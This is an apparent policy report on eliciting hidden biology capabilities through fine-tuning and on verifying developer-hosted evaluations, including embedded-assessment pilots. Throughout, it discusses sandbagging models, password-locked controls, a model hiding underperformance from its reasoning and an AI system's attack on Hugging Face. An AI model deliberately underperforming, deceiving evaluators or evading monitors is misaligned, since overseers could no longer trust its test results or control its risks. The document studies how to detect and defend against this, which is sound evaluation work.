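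The institute can also limit how much the training can teach, for example by allowing only a few weights to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store 200 bytes, about as much as a sentence or two. A change that small is very unlikely to teach a model to answer new questions across virology, so a large gain would be strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

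The institute can also limit what the training answers contain. The answers to 300 four-option questions contain at most 600 bits of information, while 300 explanations written by virologists would contain far more. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that supervised fine-tuning on very good demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning isn't automatically safer, but when it keeps the model close to its starting point, it may only strengthen what the model could already do. The institute should use bare answer letters to test whether the model is hiding something, and explanations to find out how dangerous someone could make it.

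### Whether a hosted job matches a real attacker

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this mainly as a comparison of testers' labour and skill with attackers'. In its example, a test team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists it represents and be better at eliciting capabilities. The team could not match everyone who experiments with open models, but it could use the methods those people publish, which the terrorists would also have to rely on.

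By this standard, a small institute with a hosted service is stronger than some attackers and weaker than others. Its biologists can write 300 questions with correct answers, which an amateur may not be able to do, but this advantage is probably smaller than it sounds. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which was often wrong, and the models still ended up better than Llama 7B, though below their full ability. In Ryd and colleagues' experiment, ten correct answers, which an attacker could find in a textbook, were enough to recover most of what the model was hiding.

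A government or a large criminal group that stole the weights could change every weight, train on a billion tokens of virology papers and keep trying for months. The institute might have only 20 business days, with a limit on the size of its adapter and a developer who has to approve each job. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that elicitation tests of this kind don't measure what a model could gain from tools or very large training runs. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was closer to what a rich attacker would do, but the company's own staff carried it out.

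The institute can at least check whether the adapter is limiting the score. *Bits That Count* uses excess description length to estimate how much information a given number of trainable weights can absorb, and so to predict when an adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. If the institute's fine-tuning job was well below that limit, a larger adapter would probably not have changed the result. If it was close to the limit, the institute should report the score as a minimum.

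Attackers' methods also improve after the evaluation ends. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as new techniques appear, which works as long as the developer can still change or withdraw the model. The developer can't withdraw stolen weights, so an evaluation that covers theft needs a safety margin for methods not yet invented.

### Which threats call for a fine-tuned score

A model's score after fine-tuning shows how dangerous it could become only in the hands of people who can train it. Attackers have different powers in each of three common threats, so evaluators need different measurements for each.

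| Threat | What an attacker can change | Most suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Anything | Best score after unrestricted fine-tuning, with tools |
| The developer sells fine-tuning | Whatever the service permits | Best score after training through the customer service, with its safety checks on |
| The developer serves the model unchanged | Prompts and tools only | Best score from prompting, including a helpful-only version with tools |

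The fine-tuned score is the right measure of the risk from stolen weights, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. The institute should use its best data, including full explanations, and run the largest job the developer will allow. Even then, the score is only a lower bound on what a well-funded thief could achieve. The institute should also train an open-weight model the same way to find out how much stealing the weights would add to what attackers can already get.

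When a developer sells fine-tuning, the evaluator can copy an attacker's position almost exactly by using the same service under the same rules. It should also run the job without the safety checks. Suppose the model scores 80% without them and 35% with them. The 45-point gap comes from the checks, so the developer needs to know how easily a customer could get past them. Both scores are needed because the first alone would exaggerate the danger from customers and the second alone would hide how much depends on the checks.

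If the developer serves the model unchanged, customers can't use an ability that the institute's training taught. They can use an ability that some prompt unlocks, and the evaluator may not have found that prompt. Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what such prompts could unlock. On 64 of their 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous biology knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack from the AI Security Institute that most of the team hadn't seen.

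A low score after fine-tuning is therefore reassuring even for a model that nobody outside can train, though all 65 models came from Llama 3 8B and others might behave differently. A high score is much less informative. After representation rerouting, tampering raised the score to 66%, but no prompt attack got above 28%. A developer that kept those weights secure could fairly object to a report that put customers' risk at 66%. It would be more accurate to say that the model has the knowledge but known prompts don't elicit it, since someone might later find a better prompt.

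Sandbagging complicates this case because the model itself may be a danger, as well as the person misusing it. A model that deliberately fails tests might use the hidden ability on its own initiative once people rely on it. It then does matter whether training revealed the ability or taught it, and to tell which, the evaluator needs the reference model, the learning curve or the tiny adapter as well as the final score.

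### The case for a helpful-only model with good tools

For a model served unchanged, some evaluators may reasonably prefer a helpful-only version to any fine-tuning. A person planning a biological attack would ask the model follow-up questions, have it search the literature and perhaps let it run software. An evaluator who spends 20 days building good tools and prompts may therefore learn more about that danger than one who spends 20 days training the model to answer multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can also use one helpful-only model for many different tests, while fine-tuning usually needs new data for each.

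Fine-tuning can also interfere with the capabilities it is meant to reveal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations could disrupt its own way of reasoning. For open-ended tasks such as research, people may be unable to write ideal demonstrations.

Redwood Research describes how a developer could argue that prompting such a model is enough. The developer first lists the reasons the model might underperform. Most of them, such as a general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects, should also show up while the developer trains the helpful-only version, as long as that training includes some dangerous tasks. The developer would therefore train them away. Sandbagging aimed at a few important tests could survive this training, so the developer would have to argue separately that it is unlikely.

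Unusual scores can be evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming, for example if it solves hard problems in protein chemistry but fails basic virology, or scores far below the trend set by its predecessors. To avoid such anomalies, it would have to underperform on many subjects, and ordinary training would then be more likely to remove the habit. This check is sensible for familiar skills but less useful for new ones, such as evading a safety monitor, where nobody knows what score to expect.

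The auditing game is the best evidence against relying on this argument. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, and the blue team's final verdict on it was wrong after a total of 240 person-hours. The team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, roughly as a developer would to make a helpful-only version. Refusals almost disappeared, but neither sandbagging model improved on the tests, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, though they often used data much closer to the test.

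Redwood Research also relied on a judgement that the models of the time weren't capable enough to sandbag selectively. That judgement is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when instructed to while keeping most signs of it out of its reasoning. A developer that needs to rule out selective sandbagging should add fine-tuning on the actual task, the only method that exposed both Cedar and Oak.

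## Whether results from the developer's own servers can be trusted

Reassuring results from a developer's own servers need more checking than alarming ones. Suppose the biology institute trains a new model on its 300 questions through a hosted service, and the score stays at 30%. The developer then cites the result as evidence that the model doesn't know the dangerous biology. But the developer ran the job, on a model that it supplied and wants to release. A jump to 80% would be easier to believe, because the developer has no reason to fake a finding that could delay its launch.

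### Five conditions for a credible result

Outsiders can rely on a result from hosted training if five conditions hold. Any of them can fail through an honest mistake or deceit.

1. **The developer used the right model.** The server may load an older version by mistake, or the developer may change the model between the test and the release.
2. **The job ran as specified.** The server may drop examples that its safety screen rejects, cut off long ones, or apply a different learning rate from the one the evaluator requested.
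3. **The evaluator had enough compute, time and skill.** A small adapter, a three-day window or a badly chosen setting can make the training too weak to bring out an ability.
4. **The developer did not learn the test material.** The evaluator has to upload its training data to machines that the developer controls.
5. **The evaluator can publish what it found.** If the developer can block or cut reports, the public may see mostly the reassuring ones.

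### Checking which model the server loaded

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial incentive to swap versions, because the model that customers find most useful may not be the one that does best in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators tell whether two tests used the same version without revealing anything about the model's design. Because the developer assigns the identifiers, they would guard against accidental mix-ups better than against deliberate swaps.

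The institute can also compare how the models behave. Before the training job, it sends 500 ordinary prompts to the base model and records the log-probability of a fixed reply to each. After the launch, it sends the same prompts to the public version and calculates the average difference:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ |ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ′|

ℓᵢ and ℓᵢ′ are the two log-probabilities for prompt i, and n is 500. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines, so the institute first measures d between repeated runs of one version. If d is 0.01 between repeated runs and 0.15 between the tested and public versions, the developer has probably changed the weights or the settings.

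This comparison requires a public service that returns probabilities, and the institute can't finish it until the release. It also doesn't show whether the model that answered the 500 prompts is the one the server trained. As a partial check, the institute can send the same prompts to the trained checkpoint. A short training run on biology should barely affect how a model answers questions about French history, so a large difference there would be suspicious. A developer could still cheat by training a weakened copy that matched the real model on everything except virology.

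### Forty made-up facts

To check that the training happened, the institute can hide 40 made-up facts in its training file. One might be that a fictional virus was first found in a particular duck pond. It writes a question with four answer choices for each fact.

No model can have learned these answers in advance, so the untrained model should get about 10 of the 40 right by guessing. After real training, it should get nearly all of them right. The chance of guessing 20 or more correctly is about 1 in 1,750.

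A score in between can also be informative. If the server used only a fraction f of the file, and the model learned every fact it saw, the expected score is

40f + 10(1 − f) = 10 + 30f

A score of 25 would then suggest that the server dropped half the file. The institute should spread the facts throughout the file and word them like the real questions, so that a safety screen treats both the same way. It should also rehearse the job on an open-weight model, because a light training run may not be enough to memorise every fact. In that case, a score of 25 could mean that the model half-learned the whole file.

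A high score suggests that training ran, but it doesn't show that the trained model is the one the developer will deploy, because almost any capable model can learn 40 facts. A dishonest host could also pass the check without any training by putting the file in the model's prompt, where the model can look up the answers. A model that learns all 40 facts could still withhold its knowledge of viruses.

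### A known sandbagging model as a control

The institute therefore also needs a positive control, a case where it already knows the right result. Here, that would be a model known to underperform, which the institute could make with the same service. It would pick 200 school-biology questions, of which the closed model normally gets 90% right, and train a copy to score only 30% unless the prompt contains a password. It would then run its usual training job on this locked copy, using 300 other school-biology questions and their correct answers, and test it without the password.

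If the score returns to about 90%, the procedure can undo at least one kind of sandbagging in this model. If it stays at 30%, the institute can conclude nothing from the flat score on its hazardous questions, because the same procedure failed to recover an ability the model certainly had. The learning rate may have been too low, for instance, or the adapter too small. The test with made-up facts could have missed either problem, since memorising a few sentences may take less training than undoing a lock.

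Failing this control is more informative than passing it, because a password lock added this late may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model learned by itself. The developer would also have to let the institute run a second training job on the checkpoint produced by its first, and keep the developer's safety screen from interfering with either job.

Controls take time. Testing three learning rates with two adapter sizes, and running each combination three times to measure random variation, requires 18 jobs. If each takes six hours and they run one after another, they take four and a half days, and repeating them on the locked copy brings the total to nine. That would fit within the EU Code's 20 business days but not the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator with less time should at least publish how many runs it did and which settings it tried.

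All these checks are better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception by the developer. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs of a computation could replace some of the trust that evaluators must place in the developer. Enclaves are sealed areas of a chip that can sign a record of the program they ran, but they need specially configured machines. Proofs have so far required far more computing than the job itself.

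### The mutual privacy problem

Hosted training protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private:

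P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the institute's case, the first overlap might include the exact version of the model the server loaded. The second includes the training file, which the developer needs to run the job. The definition also covers assurances, such as a guarantee that the developer has kept no copy of the file. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing and proposed arrangements for secure evaluation rarely address the evaluator's privacy.

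Even an ordinary test exposes its questions to the developer, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. A training file exposes more because it includes the correct answers. The developer can also learn from three hundred virology questions what the institute is worried about and how it words its tests.

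The developer could misuse this information to raise or lower the next model's score. If the file ends up in that model's training data, the model may do well on similar questions without any wider knowledge of viruses, and the institute may raise a false alarm. If the developer wants a low score, it could train the model to refuse or forget those topics but not related ones. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators also have reason to hide their methods and metrics, because developers may build models to meet a published metric. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, especially in areas such as cybersecurity that affect national security.

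The institute can limit the damage. It should send its 200 test questions to the trained checkpoint only after it has fixed every other setting. It can ask the developer not to retain its data, which OpenAI has agreed to for some evaluators. It could also submit decoy files on other subjects without revealing which file matters, though four decoys would make the work cost five times as much.

The made-up facts can also help show whether the developer trained a model on the institute's file. If the institute has never published them and the developer's next model gets 35 of the 40 right, the developer has almost certainly trained it on the file. A score near 10 is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the developer could have removed the made-up facts and trained on the rest.

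### Permission to publish

Evaluators who test unreleased models usually sign confidentiality agreements. Published excerpts from OpenAI's agreements let assessors use their work in non-commercial research and academic publications only if they leave out confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has let several critical evaluators publish, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo on o1. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result.

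Under the excerpts, the outputs of "Non-Public Models" are confidential, as is any work an assessor produces using them. The term covers versions and snapshots that the general public can't use on the day the assessor wants to publish. For an ordinary pre-release test, the restriction mostly ends at launch, but a fine-tuned checkpoint is never released to the public. Read literally, these terms would keep every score from the institute's trained model confidential unless OpenAI approved its publication. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an individual agreement could be less restrictive.

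Other arrangements also give developers a say in what evaluators publish. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the participating companies' most capable internal models and wrote each company a private report. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought editorial control over what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of its new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

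According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026 that include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible if a report describes a way to get past a model's safeguards, but it needs a deadline, because a developer with unlimited time for a fix can delay the report until after the launch.

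An agreement on hosted training should settle these points before the first job runs. At a minimum, the institute should be free to publish the scores it measured before and after training, the number of examples it used and the results of its controls. None of these reveals anything about how to make a virus or how the developer built the model.

### Methodology review and the gpt-oss experiment

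In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outside experts check its methods. The main example is OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss. Publishing the model's weights would let anyone fine-tune it, so before doing so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could make it reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. "High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

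According to OpenAI's paper on the experiment, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), staff first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find hidden text.

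The trained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company already rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The outside reviewers, who included METR and SecureBio, spent several weeks on the work. According to OpenAI, they received records of the model's attempts at the tests and details of the training method. The company's gpt-oss model card reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI added training data on fixing faulty laboratory protocols, created a new test of that skill, replaced an out-of-date virology test and tried giving the model better tools and instructions.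 It published its reasons for rejecting the other recommendations.

OpenAI thought outsiders' own evaluations would probably not have revealed the worst case, because few outsiders could run training on this scale, and that they could contribute more by checking OpenAI's claims. It hopes to use such reviews in other cases where outsiders can't practically run an evaluation themselves.

The review improved the work, since an out-of-date virology test could have given a misleading picture of what the model knew. But the reviewers had to trust the scores, and OpenAI decided which of their suggestions to follow. OpenAI also had an interest in the training not working too well, because a "High" result would have been awkward when it was preparing to release the model. It did, however, publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training and look for a higher score,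 which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model.

Hosted training could provide part of that missing check. After reviewing the method, the institute could ask the developer to rerun the training program with 300 questions the institute had written. The institute wouldn't need its own infrastructure or much skill in reinforcement learning, and the developer couldn't have chosen the data to suit the result.

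### The September pledges on embedded assessment

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the main argument for this approach. Outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, but a model can cause harm earlier, while only the developer's staff are using it. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Evaluators using a hosted training service would learn little about these procedures or about harm earlier in development.

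In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, starting with embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such a pledge and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September.

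OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which studies how models work inside.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers, and tools and compute for tests |
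| Goodfire | What happens inside models during a training run | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sampling from checkpoints; records of training, evaluation and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

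None of the four is confirmed to have permission to train a model. OpenAI's descriptions of Apollo's and METR's access, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't mention training, and neither does Transluce's account of its own terms. METR is allowed to run "elicitation experiments", which could include fine-tuning, but the access described is to sampling and records. Apollo's tools and compute for independent testing could be enough for a small training job if OpenAI permitted one. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, which doesn't require changing the weights.

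### The terms of the agreements

Apollo will publish two reports. As Mowshowitz relays the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can check. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to describe these limits an essential part of the pilot.

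The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are stricter in one important way, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

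These terms would be useful in a hosted training agreement. If a developer removed the institute's biology questions from a report, readers would lose little as long as they still had the scores. If it removed the scores, the institute could at least tell readers that it had them and that the developer wouldn't release them. The ban on results from internal-only models would be much worse, because every checkpoint the institute trains is internal only.

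### Criticism of the pilot

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list.

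Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's pledge an "overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how the company works with outsiders, but OpenAI had recently fired him. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that dismissals like theirs make employees afraid to speak openly and weaken third-party accountability. This matters for embedded assessment even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, because assessors depend on staff who are willing to point out problems.

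OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to answer most of its questions, because these include how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them and how they behave in tests. Nightingale's researchers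 said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work could still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent evidence.

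### How the three routes compare

| Condition | Hosted training | Methodology review | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model | Partly: comparing versions catches mistakes but not a careful swap | Reviewers rely on the developer's records | Potentially the strongest, if assessors can see which weights the server loads |
| Job ran as specified | Mostly, if the made-up facts and the control both work | Reviewers can check the method, but see a run that the developer carried out | Assessors could check code and logs where their access allows |
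| Enough compute, time and skill | Often doubtful; the sandbagging control can expose a weak job | Strong: the developer's own staff and computers | Weeks or months of work, but no established right to train |
| Test material stays private | No: the developer receives the training file | Usually no: the developer knows the tests it runs | Hard to ensure on the developer's premises and devices |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract; a private checkpoint is a special problem | OpenAI published the results and its response to the reviewers | Reports allowed, with redactions; Transluce can't report on internal-only models |

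None of the three meets all five conditions, and they mostly fail different ones. Methodology review is the best way to find out what a well-funded attacker could do with a full-scale training run, but outsiders learn only about the experiment the developer chose to run. Embedded assessors can find out how the company trained the model and how its staff use it, but they can't run the institute's test for hidden knowledge without permission to train the model.

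Hosted training therefore complements the other two. The institute could run its own small job, with its own questions and controls, while embedded assessors watched the developer's side. The assessors could check that the weights the server loaded had the same cryptographic hash as those the developer later released. This check would take an assessor a few hours and would fix the institute's biggest remaining problem. OpenAI's published description of the pilot doesn't clearly give any of the four assessors the access to do this.

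Embedded assessors might not need a separate hosted service if the developer let them train models freely, because they could then do most of what the service offers and also check the servers. But only a few organisations can send staff to live near a developer for months, and the developer approves who comes. A hosted service would let a small university group in another country repeat the institute's experiment in a week, using questions that neither the developer nor the institute had written.
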